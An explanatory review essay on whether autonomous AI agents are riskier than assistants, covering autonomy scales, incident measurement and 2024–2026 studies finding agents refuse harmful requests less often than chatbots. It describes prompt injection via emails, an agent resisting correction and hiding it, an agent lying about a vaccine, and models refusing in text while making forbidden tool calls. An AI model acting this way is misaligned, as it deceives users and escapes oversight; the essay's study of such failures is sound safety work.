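# Are Autonomous AI Agents Riskier than AI Assistants? The Evidence from 2024 to 2026

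## Assistants, agents and the problem of choosing early

An AI assistant answers questions, drafts text or recommends a course of action, while a person decides what to do and does it. An AI agent carries out a series of actions itself, with limited human checking. Both usually run on a large language model, a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to produce text in reply to its input. Most people first used these models as assistants, in the form of chatbots, but agents followed quickly. Of the 30 prominent agent products that Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) catalogued in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, 24 came out or gained major agent features in 2024 or 2025.

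Companies largely decide how much their AI products do on their own. They, or governments regulating them, could therefore have favoured assistants and held agents back. Whether that would have been wise depends on which design does more harm, but they had to decide while agents were still new and there was little evidence about them.

### One inbox, two designs

Suppose someone has 4,000 unread emails. An assistant reads the senders and subject lines and lists 3,100 newsletters and expired offers that could be deleted. The person skims the list, notices an airline booking among the offers, takes it off the list and deletes the rest. With an agent, the person types "clear out my inbox" and goes to lunch. The agent searches the mailbox and deletes emails in batches, including the airline booking, reading the mail program's confirmation after each batch before starting the next.

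The model may well have made the same mistake both times, but in the assistant's case a person stood between the mistake and its effect. Staufer and colleagues similarly write that chatbots often cause harm when people act on their output, for instance by running malicious code a chatbot wrote, while agents can cause harm directly. This distinction doesn't establish which route causes more harm, since a person faced with 3,100 subject lines may not skim them very well.

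A language model only produces text. It can delete an email because other software treats part of that text as a command. This command, known as a tool call, is a structured line that names a tool ("delete messages") and supplies the details (which messages). The software around the model is called the harness. According to Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right*, the harness repeatedly calls the model, handles the tool calls and determines when to stop.

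The harness can also restrict the agent. *Trustworthy agents in practice*, by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gives the example of an agent that files expense claims. The model can read a hotel receipt without tools but needs them to submit the claim, and a line in the harness can require the user's confirmation first. Anthropic's users can also set a permission for each kind of action: always allow, ask first, or block. If a user lets an email agent sort messages freely but makes it ask before deleting any, the agent becomes much more like an assistant.

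### A scale with five steps

Assistant and agent are thus two ends of a scale. The best-known attempt to mark it off comes from three researchers at the University of Washington, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. They define autonomy as the extent to which a system's designers mean it to operate without its user's involvement, and they name each level after the role left to the user. Applied to the inbox, the levels look like this:

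| Level | The user's role | Clearing the inbox |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | The user works through the mail and asks for suggestions along the way |
| L2 | Collaborator | User and system agree on a plan and divide the folders; the user can take over at any point |
| L3 | Consultant | The system plans and does the sorting, and asks about preferences, such as whether to keep receipts |
| L4 | Approver | The system does the job and stops only when stuck, or at steps that need a signature, such as permanent deletion |
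| L5 | Observer | The system does everything; the user can read a log or switch it off |

Feng and colleagues give the example of a user asking for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. They keep the model, the tools, the computer and the wording of the request the same at every level of autonomy. At L1, the user plans the research, and the system suggests search terms and summarises reports. At L5, the system returns a finished report with data analysis and charts. Because the model is equally capable at both levels, they treat autonomy as a design decision separate from capability.

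They also separate autonomy from what they call agency, which depends partly on the tools a system can use. A program that runs unsupervised all day but can only use a calculator has high autonomy and can do little damage, while a system that can use email, files and a bank account but asks before each step has low autonomy and can affect much more. If a study gives a model more tools and less supervision at the same time, readers cannot tell from the result which change mattered.

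The levels also don't measure risk in equal steps. Feng and colleagues imagine an L5 agent that can earn money entirely on its own and an L4 agent that needs one click of approval to do the same. The L4 agent might pass a safety test that the L5 agent fails, though the two pose similar risks in practice.

Staufer and colleagues note that definitions of an agent differ from field to field. For their index, they required at least L2, the ability to change things on a computer, and at least three tool calls in a row without step-by-step instructions. Others would draw the line between assistant and agent higher. When comparing harm, it usually helps most to know whether the user or the system performs the step that has consequences.

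Staufer and colleagues placed chat-first products such as Claude and Gemini at L1 to L3 on the autonomy scale, and agents that operate a web browser at L4 to L5. The level of business platforms changed between setup and use. People set up an automated workflow with some AI help, at L1 or L2, but the finished workflow often ran at L3 to L5, triggered by an incoming email with nobody present. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent could answer questions or act on websites in the same chat window, so users might not anticipate which request would trigger a real action.

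The same model can also power both an assistant and an agent. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it made the model available in its chat service, Claude.ai, and its coding agent, Claude Code, the Free Press Journal reported in *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5 for general public*. Whether Fable 5 is an assistant or an agent depends on the harness and its settings.

### Deciding before the effects are known

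The difficulty of deciding early about a new technology is called the Collingridge dilemma, after David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy who set it out in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that to avoid a technology's harmful effects, people must know that it has or will have them, and they must be able to change the technology. These two conditions seldom hold at the same time. Early on, people can still change the technology but know too little about its effects to justify doing so. Collingridge wrote that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

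The information problem is that people know too little early on, and the power problem is that change is difficult later. Collingridge used the motor car as his example, which the philosopher Croy (1996) retells in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 a government could have changed the design and use of cars with little trouble, but nobody could have foreseen air pollution or the consequences of leaded petrol. Decades later everyone could see the damage, but change had become hard.

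It is hard to predict the effects of a young technology because it is still changing, and because many of its effects appear only once people deploy it, scale it up and build it into their economic and social lives, a point that *Social Control of Technological Risks* makes in restating the dilemma. Changing the technology later is hard because technologies come to depend on one another, so altering one means altering many. For agents, this power problem would arise if firms rebuilt their work around unsupervised systems and could no longer easily put people back. Staufer and colleagues cite a McKinsey survey from mid-2025 in which 62% of 1,993 companies were at least experimenting with agents. That shows wide interest, though companies can still stop an experiment fairly easily.

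Croy thinks the dilemma is too stark. With most technologies, people are somewhere between complete ignorance and knowledge that arrives too late, and they can predict some effects with some reliability. He contrasts the car of 1908 with the electric car of 1990, which was also new but whose consequences people could forecast far better because they had lived with cars for most of a century. An email agent seems closer to the electric car. The model inside it is familiar from chatbots, the mail program is decades old, and people have long handed their correspondence to secretaries. People are less familiar with how a model behaves over hundreds of steps with nobody watching. Croy's objection also bears on Collingridge's remedy, which was to prefer decisions that are easy to reverse. Without some ability to predict harm, nobody can tell how much to give up to keep a decision reversible.

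The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment written with guidance from more than 100 experts, describes a more recent version of this problem, specific to AI, as an "evidence dilemma". AI systems change quickly, but evidence about their effects takes time to collect. Policymakers who act early risk imposing rules that do not work or do harm, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. The phrase dates from the report's first edition (2025). *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) repeated that edition's warning that waiting could "even make mitigation impossible" if capabilities advanced suddenly.

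Bengio and colleagues trace the shortage of evidence to several causes. Developers cannot reliably predict how a new model will behave, and tests before release are a poor guide to how it will behave in real use. Companies know things about their products that outsiders do not. Competition rewards companies for moving quickly, and major laws take years to pass while the best systems improve from month to month.

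In both dilemmas, acting early means acting with little knowledge and acting late can be harmful, but the harm from delay differs. For Collingridge, the problem is that the technology becomes entrenched. In the evidence dilemma, people may be harmed in the meantime, even if the technology would still be easy to change. Bengio and colleagues also give more weight to the risk of acting too early, since an ineffective rule can become entrenched too. Evidence about AI also goes out of date much faster than evidence about cars did. Bengio and colleagues report that between early 2025 and early 2026, the programming tasks that agents could reliably complete grew from under ten minutes of a person's work to about half an hour. Even a careful measurement of how often a 2024 agent went wrong describes a product that most people had stopped using two years later.

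### What a fair comparison needs

How much anyone knew about the risks of agents and assistants depends on the standard of evidence. A comparison that could settle which is riskier has to hold some factors fixed and measure several others.

A fair comparison of agents and assistants has to hold the task and the model fixed. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that testing "an agent" means testing a model and a harness together. If an agent built on a new model does more damage than a chatbot built on an old one, the model may be the reason. The task may also be the reason. People give agents software to change and ask chatbots about their health, and these tasks can go wrong in different ways whether an agent or a chatbot does them.

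Harm then has to be measured against how much people use the systems, an idea that Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) borrow from epidemiology in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*. They argue that a raw count of incidents mixes up how readily people notice and report incidents, how much people use the systems, and how often each use does harm. They call the amount of use "exposure" and define it as the opportunity for harm to occur. They would have an analyst begin with a question of fixed form. For the inbox, it might be "Among people who clear an inbox with an AI system's help, how many lose a message they needed, per year?" If the plausible range for an answer spans more than a factor of a hundred and better data are lacking, they recommend giving no estimate.

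An agent's measured failure rate depends on the unit of exposure. If an agent loses one important message per thousand inboxes and makes 200 tool calls per inbox, it loses one per 200,000 tool calls. Both rates are correct, but only the rate per inbox can be compared with an assistant's, because an assistant may make no tool calls at all.

Severity matters as well as frequency, since one wiped customer database does more harm than a hundred lost newsletters. An incident count can also hide how many people or conversations were affected. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection built from news reports, for cases in which chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. But some entries covered many cases, and the twelve together represented between 10,014 and 110,025 cases.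 The number of entries grew sixfold, while the number of cases grew at least five-thousandfold.

Reporting is uneven as well. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, notes that incident databases depend on media coverage and over-represent large, English-speaking companies. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which examines 1,331 incidents involving children, adds that such records favour sudden and legally visible events, while harms that build slowly, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot, rarely give journalists anything to report. This probably exaggerates the risk of agents relative to assistants, because an agent's deletion of a database is easy to date and attribute, while the harm from following an assistant's bad advice may look like the user's own mistake.

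The last requirement is to compare each design with what would have happened without it. Bengio and colleagues report that some AI companies already frame their risk tolerance this way, in terms of how much risk a new model adds to that from existing models and other technologies. People also delete the wrong messages when they clear their inboxes by hand, or miss messages in the clutter if they never clear them. The comparison should include benefits too, because a design that does slightly more harm may save much more work.

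A bare count of incidents can mislead. Suppose that in one year the press reports 30 cases in which an agent deleted an email somebody needed, and 10 in which a person deleted one because an assistant recommended it.

| What the analyst works out | Agents | Assistants | Which looks worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported losses | 30 | 10 | Agents |
| Reported losses per million inboxes, if agents cleared 3 million and assistants helped with 200,000 | 10 | 50 | Assistants |
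| The same rate, if agents cleared 300,000 and assistants helped with 2 million | 100 | 5 | Agents |
| All losses per million in that last case, if the press hears of 1 in 3 agent losses and 1 in 100 assistant losses | 300 | 500 | Assistants |
| Hours of trouble per million, if an agent's loss costs 10 hours and an assistant's costs 2 | 3,000 | 1,000 | Agents |

The answer changes with each new piece of information, even though the reported count stays the same. Counting the time saved can change it again. If an agent saves each user ten minutes more than an assistant does, clearing a million inboxes saves about 167,000 extra hours and causes 2,000 extra hours of trouble. For a task where a mistake could lose a payment or a patient's record, the extra harm could easily outweigh the time saved.

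## Arguments that risk grows with autonomy

In 2024 there were plenty of arguments about whether agents were riskier than assistants but very little data, because the agents of the time barely worked. *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World* (Toner, Bansemer et al., 2024) describes a workshop on agents that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, held that May for lawyers, engineers and policy researchers. The participants asked one agent to reserve a specific book at a specific library branch in Washington, D.C., and it reserved the wrong book at the wrong branch. People could learn little about the harm agents do from a system like that, so they reasoned from the design instead.

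A month before the workshop, Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) had already argued the central claim in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, that more autonomous systems have greater potential for accidents from misunderstood instructions and for misuse with large effects. Most of them worked at Google. They used "advanced AI assistants" to mean systems that plan and carry out series of actions for a user, that is, agents.

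### How autonomy could add to harm

Most obviously, autonomy gives people fewer chances to stop an error. Suppose a model makes a harmful mistake in one task out of 100. An agent that nobody checks then causes harm in one task out of 100. If a person reviews an assistant's proposals and catches four out of five such mistakes, the assistant causes harm in one task out of 500. If the person catches only one in ten, the rate is one in 111, which is little better than the agent's. The strength of the argument therefore depends on how many mistakes people catch, which has to be measured.

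Reducing the risk by checking agents more closely is difficult. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) compares AI agents with human agents such as employees, brokers and lawyers. Economists have long studied the risks of delegating to human agents, who know more about what they are doing than the person who hired them. Watching them closely enough to be sure of their work defeats the purpose of hiring them. Employers reduce this risk partly with bonuses and the threat of dismissal. Kolt doubts that such incentives would change how software pursues a goal, and expects that AI agents may act too fast, and in too many places at once, for people to monitor.

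*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the value of a human check with a false alarm from 1980. Computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America, and bomber crews rushed to their stations. People then compared different warning systems and found the error. The example shows a human check working, but the computers had only given information, as an assistant does, and that alone was enough to start preparations for war.

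A second mechanism is that an agent can take an action that cannot be undone before a person has a chance to stop it. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener, whom Kolt quotes, warned about machines whose action is "so fast and irrevocable" that people cannot intervene before it is complete. An agent that moves 3,000 emails to a bin does little damage if the bin keeps them for a month, but an email sent to the wrong person cannot be retrieved. The same is true when a person sends an email that an assistant drafted, but that person might notice the wrong address before sending it. Toner and colleagues recommend an "undo" function wherever possible, and agents that can recognise an irreversible step and ask for approval before taking it. They add that halting an agent halfway can itself do harm, so it may need a safe state to return to.

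Agents also tend to have wider access to data and systems, because they need it to be useful. Mitchell and colleagues point out that an agent given access to a bank account for shopping could also empty the account. They wrote in February 2025 that this risk had made companies hold back from agents that buy things on their own. That restraint was already weakening. On 23 January, OpenAI had released Operator, an agent that used a web browser to order groceries and book flights. Access also matters for deliberate misuse. Kolt notes that an agent can run a campaign of fraudulent emails rather than just explain how to run one, as a chatbot can.

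Access becomes more dangerous when an agent reads material written by strangers. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in an email or web page so that the model follows them instead of its user's. An assistant summarising the inbox might then produce a misleading summary, while an agent with permission to send mail might forward the user's bank statements to the attacker. *A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents* (Su, Luo et al., 2025) adds that many agents keep a memory between tasks. A false fact or hostile instruction stored there can affect the agent's later work, even long after the user has deleted the email it came from.

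Autonomy could also increase risk by making it harder to assign responsibility for harm. Kolt imagines a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The user doesn't say which methods are acceptable, when the agent should ask for consent or whether it may pass work to other agents. If the agent cheats customers, courts will have trouble deciding who is at fault, because they often have to establish what somebody knew or could have foreseen. Toner and colleagues warn that if courts hold that software has no state of mind, its developers and users may escape liability too. Companies take more care when they are liable for harm. After credit card providers became liable for fraud, they developed better security and fraud fell.

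Kolt analyses the problem using the law of agency, which governs people who act on others' behalf, but does not argue that this law already applies to AI. The leading American summary of that law treats a computer program as merely an instrument of the person using it, though some legal scholars disagree. Responsibility can also be unclear with an assistant. Toner and colleagues mention a chatbot that contributes to a user's suicide, where it makes little sense to hold the user responsible for the chatbot's conduct.

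### From fourteen values to one conclusion

Mitchell and colleagues, who worked at the AI company Hugging Face, make the most sweeping claim: the more control a user gives up, the more risks to people arise. They use a scale with five levels, based on how much of a program's course the model determines:

1. The model's output has no effect on what the program does next.
2. The model chooses between paths that a programmer has written.
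3. The model chooses which tool to use and with what details.
4. The model decides which steps to take and when to stop.
5. The model writes new code and runs it.

They then collected statements about what agents are and what good or harm they do, drawing on research papers, product marketing, industry surveys, case studies and news articles. They used these statements to list 14 values and assess how the risks and benefits for each would change as autonomy increased. They judged that risk grows with autonomy for nine values: accuracy, consistency, flexibility, humanlikeness, privacy, safety, security, trust and truthfulness. They found that more autonomy could help or harm the other five (assistiveness, efficiency, equity, relevance and sustainability).

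This is an orderly analysis of what people had written about agents, but it contains no measured rates of harm. Its judgements also vary in quality. The security judgement has a clear mechanism behind it. Up to the fourth level, developers control what code the agent can use and can block it from contacting outsiders, but an agent that writes its own code may open a breach nobody foresaw. For humanlikeness, the only reason given is that every level carries the risk, which is no reason to think the risk grows. A tally of values also cannot show whether total harm rises, because it doesn't measure how large or likely each harm is.

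The conclusion in their title is narrower than the general claim that risk grows with autonomy. It applies to agents that write and run code "beyond predefined constraints", and they think systems that leave people some control offer a better balance of risk and benefit. How much damage an agent can do depends largely on its constraints. A coding agent that writes and runs new code on a sealed-off computer with no internet connection can do much less damage than a fourth-level agent that can only choose among existing tools, if one of those tools makes bank transfers.

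Su and colleagues reached a similar ranking a few months later. They compared older AI systems, standalone language models, and agents along six dimensions, including control of resources and effects on the outside world, and rated agents the highest security risk. They too synthesized existing literature, and they gave examples of attacks but no rates. The agreement among these works is also weaker evidence than it appears, because they are not independent. Gabriel and Kolt both co-wrote the CSET workshop report, and Mitchell and colleagues cite Gabriel and colleagues.

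### Systems with goals

A separate argument concerns a system's goals, and it would apply even if people watched every step. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues make this argument about future agents at least as capable as people. The lead author, computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also leads the *International AI Safety Report*.

The argument begins with the difficulty of giving a system exactly the right goal. Developers may leave out something people care about, or the system may learn a different goal that happens to produce the same behaviour in training. Gabriel and colleagues describe a hypothetical agent that schedules meetings for a user who likes restaurants. When a pandemic begins, the user would rather avoid restaurants, but the agent has learned to book them rather than to do what the user wants. It therefore lies about how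 well a vaccine works to persuade the user to eat out.

A system can reach almost any goal more easily if it stays switched on and has more resources. A capable agent with a slightly wrong goal would therefore have reason to avoid being corrected, and to hide that it was doing so while people could still stop it. Gabriel and colleagues specify that the danger arises when more money, power or energy would keep improving the agent's score, and when that score differs a lot from what people want. They also report that there is no scientific consensus on whether this could threaten humanity's existence.

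Bengio and colleagues argue that dangerous agency requires intelligence, a range of possible actions ("affordances") and goal-directedness. A system is goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another, other things being equal, as a chess program prefers winning to losing. They think removing any one of the three should prevent most ways of losing control.

The proposed alternative, "Scientist AI", would have no goals and could only answer questions. One part would generate theories that explain the data. Another would estimate the probability of an answer by averaging the theories' predictions, giving more weight to theories that are simple and fit the data well. If two theories were equally good and one predicted that an action would certainly do harm while the other predicted none, the system would put the probability of harm at 50%, whereas an ordinary system might settle on one theory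 and be confidently wrong. Each question would have only one correct probability, so the system could not choose an answer for its effect on the world.

Scientist AI could also supervise agents by estimating the probability that a proposed action would do harm and blocking the action if that probability exceeds a set threshold. In early 2025, however, it was a research plan. Researchers had tried the underlying methods only on short theories in specific fields, and real training would only approximate the ideal answers. LawZero, the non-profit organisation that Bengio founded to develop the idea, later published a formal safety case for it. The case rests on assumptions and covers only the risk that the question-answering system develops hidden goals, not misuse, unintentional errors or agents built on top of the system.

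LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* argues that ordinary chatbots can also have unintended goals, because developers train them to please people, which teaches the models to "care" about the effects of their answers. On this view, a company that replaced its agents with chatbots would reduce what its systems could do, but the systems would still be goal-directed.

### Objections to the case

Toner and colleagues treat the difference between agents and other systems as a matter of degree, based on four traits: complex goals, complex surroundings, independent planning and direct action. A chatbot that advises a hacker is less agentic than a program that wins a staged hacking contest, which is less agentic than one that breaks into a real company. If the difference is gradual, "agents are riskier than assistants" is not a single claim that holds or fails for every product. Risk could still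 rise with autonomy, just as driving becomes more dangerous with speed even though no clear boundary separates slow from fast.

A more damaging objection is that assistants also cause harm through the people who use them. Most of the past accidents that Gabriel and colleagues found involved chatbots. Microsoft's Bing Chat had sent users hostile and manipulative messages, and a news report had connected another chatbot with a user's suicide. Their most alarming-sounding example of an agent was ChaosGPT, which an anonymous user had given the goal of destroying humanity. It searched Google for weapons of mass destruction, saved the results and tried to persuade another AI system to ignore its safety rules. These cases show that a system without any tools can do serious harm if somebody believes it or becomes attached to it. They don't show that agents were safer, because agents were rare and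 clumsy at the time.

An assistant can also be turned into an agent. Small open-source projects such as AutoGPT did this in 2023 by adding a harness with a web browser and other tools to chatbots. Bengio and colleagues concede that somebody could do the same with Scientist AI. A user could repeatedly ask it what an agent would do to reach some goal, carry out each answer automatically and report back what happened. A company that offers only an assistant therefore protects people who use it as intended, but may do little to stop a determined customer who can connect the model to other software. To prevent this, the company would have to control access to the model or refuse dangerous requests.

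Limiting what a system can access may reduce risk more than limiting how independently it acts, because permissions keep working even when the person approving each step is tired or clicks "yes" without reading. Bengio and colleagues accept a version of this point, writing that people might safely operate agents with narrow abilities and a narrow range of actions, such as driving a car. But narrow permissions make an agent less useful, and Mitchell and colleagues worry that an agent able to write its own code could get around them. None of these works compared the two approaches experimentally.

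### Which claims can be measured

Researchers could test most of the mechanisms by giving the same model the same tasks both as an assistant and as an agent.

| Claim | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|
| People stop errors that an unsupervised agent would carry out | The share of planted errors that people catch in an assistant's proposals |
| Agents' mistakes are harder to undo | The share of mistakes that users can reverse under each design, and the cost of doing so |
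| Wider access makes failures worse | The damage one agent does with broad and with narrow permissions |
| Hostile content does more harm through agents | How often planted instructions lead to harm with and without tools |
| Unclear responsibility makes companies careless | Accident rates before and after a change in liability law |
| Capable systems with goals will resist control | The behaviour of current models in staged tests, which is only indirect evidence about future ones |

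These tests were hard to run in 2024. Most examined a model's text, but an agent's risks also depend on the websites, programs and people it deals with. Toner and colleagues warned that without realistic test environments, people would discover most of the risks through what agents did in the real world. They also suggested collecting data on how many people and businesses used agents and for what, which would help turn incident counts into rates.

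No such rate is available for the catastrophe that Bengio and colleagues fear. They say its likelihood is very hard to establish, and they base their case for caution on its severity.

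## The same model tested as a chatbot and as an agent

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help with fraud or harassment. Between 2024 and 2026, several research groups tested whether a model that refuses such requests as a chatbot also refuses them as an agent. Most found that agents refused less often. The difference ranged from almost nothing to more than 80 percentage points, depending on the model, the harness and the requests.

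These experiments come closest to a fair comparison of the two designs, because they test the same model, and sometimes the exact same request, in both. But the users in them want something harmful, so the results don't apply to an ordinary person whose agent oversteps while clearing an inbox or obeys a prompt injection. Refusal rates also don't measure how much harm results, which depends on how many people make such requests and whether the agent can carry them out.

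### The first experiments

*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, October 2024) tested whether agents would help malicious users. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and the security company Gray Swan AI wrote 110 harmful tasks in 11 categories, including fraud, harassment and cybercrime. One task was to find a seller of fake passports and email an order. The tools were simulated, so the agent sent no real emails. Each task had a harmless version, such as emailing a consulate to report a lost passport, which showed whether the agent could do that kind of work.

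When asked plainly, with no attempt to trick them, Mistral Large 2 refused 1% of the harmful tasks, GPT-4o mini 22%, GPT-4o 49%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 85% and Llama 3.1 405B 88%. When Andriushchenko and colleagues added an instruction to refuse harmful requests, GPT-4o's refusal rate rose to 83%, but Mistral Large 2's rose only to 33%. Many of the agents complied far too readily, but these main results cover only agents, so they don't show how much of that compliance came from being agents.

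*Why Are Web AI Agents More Vulnerable Than Standalone LLMs?* (Chiang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o first as a chatbot and then as an agent in OpenHands, an open-source harness that let it operate a web browser. The model received the same ten harmful requests in each setup, three times each. The websites were mock-ups of services such as Gmail and LinkedIn. The chatbot refused all 30 times, while the agent refused 16 times and completed the harmful task 10 times.

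They then turned the chatbot into the agent one component at a time, and blamed three features for the difference:

1. **The position of the user's goal.** The harness copied the goal into the system prompt, the standing instructions that normally come from a developer. Refusals fell from 30 to 28. Chiang and colleagues suggest that safety training seldom covers harmful requests in that position.
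2. **Choosing one action at a time.** Refusals fell to 22, compared with 25 when the model planned all its actions at the start. A single step, such as typing an address into a box, may look harmless on its own.
3. **Observing the results.** The harness gave the model a running record of web pages and its own earlier actions, and refusals fell to 16.

The harness also rephrased the user's request before passing it on. Refusals rose from 16 to 20 when the rephrasing was switched off, perhaps because it had made some requests sound milder.

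With only ten requests, differences of two to six refusals are too small to rank these features reliably. The experiment also shows that an agent can be willing to do harm but unable to carry it out. On real websites, the agent refused outright only 3 times out of 30, but Chiang and colleagues found that it completed just one harmful task because it struggled with the more complicated pages. That protection could not last as agents improved.

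### Larger tests on open models

In 2026, researchers repeated the comparison with many more requests. They mostly used open models, which anyone can download and examine from the inside. In *Tool Specifications Matter*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small model Meta released in 2024, on 400 harmful requests. As a chatbot, the model received its default system prompt and the request. As an agent, it received the same request with a description of its role, instructions for using tools and a list of the tools available. It refused 58% of the requests as a chatbot and 3% as an agent.

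Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, moved from chat to agent use in stages to see where refusals fell. They tested eight open models on AgentHarm's requests, and Llama 3.1 8B again had the largest drop. It refused 94% of the requests in ordinary chat and 96% after a system prompt that encouraged tool use but supplied no tools. It refused 55% when it could see the relevant tools but was told to answer in prose, and 10% when it was told to act.

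All eight models refused less often when instructed to act than in chat, by 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points. Showing them the tools, even without an instruction to use them, accounted for 23% to 62% of the drop, depending on the model. Part of the measured difference may come from the scoring, because Rodríguez and colleagues used another language model to judge the chat replies but software to detect harmful tool calls. The choice of requests also affects refusal rates. The same small Llama model refused 58% of chat requests in one of these studies and 94% in the other.

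Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law for *Behavior Beyond Text*. Their agents had tools for jobs such as changing a student's grade or making a bank transfer. A tool call counted as unsafe if it broke one of 20 fixed rules, for instance by leaving out a required approval. The main measure was how often a model that refused a harmful request in chat made an unsafe call for the same request when it had tools. This rate ranged from 10% to 52%.

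| Model | Harmful requests not refused in chat | Harmful requests leading to an unsafe tool call | Unsafe calls among requests refused in chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 25% | 54% | 52% |
| Mistral 7B | 57% | 35% | 29% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24% | 29% | 23% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37% | 17% | 13% |
| Command R 7B | 33% | 11% | 10% |

The last column covers only requests that the chatbot refused, so it can only show changes for the worse. Across all the harmful requests, Mistral, Gemma and Command R made unsafe calls less often as agents than they failed to refuse as chatbots. The two failures aren't equivalent, because a chatbot can fail to refuse and still give a useless answer, and an agent can ignore its tools and answer harmfully in text. Command R used a tool for only 11% of harmful requests, but all of those calls were unsafe. Its low figure reflects a tendency to avoid tools more than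 an ability to tell when to use them.

The prompts also differed in wording, since the agent prompts named particular tools and the chat prompts mentioned none. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of this wording from the effect of having tools. Pan and colleagues avoided the problem by keeping the user's request the same. Their comparison is cleaner, but the refusal rates they report for it come from a single small model.

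### Refusing in text while acting

An agent can also refuse a request in its text and carry it out through tool calls in the same run. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, looked for this in six leading models of early 2026, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2. They scored the text and the tool calls separately in 17,420 runs with simulated tools. The experiment tests whether an agent's words reliably indicate its actions. It had no chatbot version, so it can't show whether agents behave worse than chatbots.

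The models' text replies often weren't a good guide to their actions. Even when instructed to check that each action was authorised, the models refused in text but made a forbidden tool call 219 times, in about 5% of the runs with harmful requests. When instructed to use tools freely, GPT-5.2 refused in text 266 times and made a forbidden call in 211 of those runs. In some runs it replaced personal details with "[REDACTED]" in its reply while passing the real details to a tool.

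Some of these cases may be less serious than they look. A model might open a file, find private records and then decline to repeat them. Cartagena and Teixeira still count this as a failure, because in a real system the query would already have gone through.

Under neutral instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided forbidden calls in 80% of runs, compared with 21% to 33% for the other five models, mostly because it made no tool calls at all in 74% of runs. Among runs with at least one call, all six models avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time. Those figures are low partly because, in most of the six fields, the scoring counted any use of a tool that read sensitive data as forbidden.

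The system prompt strongly affected how the agents behaved. GPT-5.2 avoided forbidden calls in 16% of runs when told to use tools freely and in 73% when told to check authorisation first. Gupta and colleagues found a similar effect in open models. Among requests the models refused in chat, replacing a neutral prompt with a safety reminder cut the share that led to unsafe calls from 25% to 3% for Gemma, but only from 63% to 39% for Qwen. A company that sells an agent can therefore greatly change how often the agent refuses without changing its model or tools.

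### How tool descriptions weaken refusal

To explain the gap, researchers examined the open models' activations, the long lists of numbers that represent text and change as it passes through a model's layers. Subtracting the average activations for many harmless requests from the average for many harmful ones gives the refusal direction. In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues found that adding this direction to a chatbot's activations could make it refuse harmless requests, while removing it made the chatbot refuse less often.

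Researchers can also use the refusal direction to score each new request. The score is *h* · *r* / |*r*|, where *h* is the request's list of activations and *r* is the refusal direction. It measures how far the activations extend along that direction. A high score means the model represents the request much as it represents other harmful requests.

Pan and colleagues tested how well this score separated harmful requests from harmless ones as they turned a chatbot's input into an agent's. They used a measure called AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. For Llama 3.1 8B, they found:

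| Input | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 0.927 |
| Chat with harmless text added, to match the agent input's length | 0.916 |
| Chat with a description of the agent's role | 0.933 |
| The same, with instructions for using tools | 0.891 |
| The same, with tool descriptions as structured data (the full agent) | 0.740 |
| The full agent, with the tool descriptions in plain text | 0.885 |
| The full agent, with nonsense words in the structured descriptions | 0.776 |

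Most of the loss in separation came with the tool descriptions. Harnesses usually write these as structured data, with brackets, labelled fields and a data type for each detail, so that other software can read the model's tool calls. This format mattered more than what the tools could do. Putting the same information in plain text restored most of the separation, while keeping the structure and replacing the meaningful words with nonsense barely helped. Two other small models, Qwen3 8B and Mistral 7B, showed the same pattern. The extra length wasn't the cause, because a chat input of about the same length scored almost as well as a short one. That control covers only this internal score, since Pan and colleagues don't report how often the models refused the longer chat inputs.

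They also tested whether the format affects behaviour. They measured how the model's activations changed when structured descriptions replaced plain ones. For harmful requests, the change pointed away from refusal at every layer. When they subtracted this change from the activations as the model wrote, without altering the input, refusals rose from 5% to 47.5% and harmful tool calls fell from 95% to 45%. Subtracting twice as much garbled 78% of the outputs. The change in activations therefore contributes to harmful calls, but subtracting it is a crude way to prevent them.

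Pan and colleagues suggest that the behaviour comes from training, where models repeatedly see structured tool descriptions followed by tool calls and may learn to treat the format as a cue to act. Cartagena and Teixeira propose that developers train models to be safe mostly by rating their text, and give less attention to which tools they choose. Both explanations are hypotheses, and neither group traced the behaviour back through a model's training.

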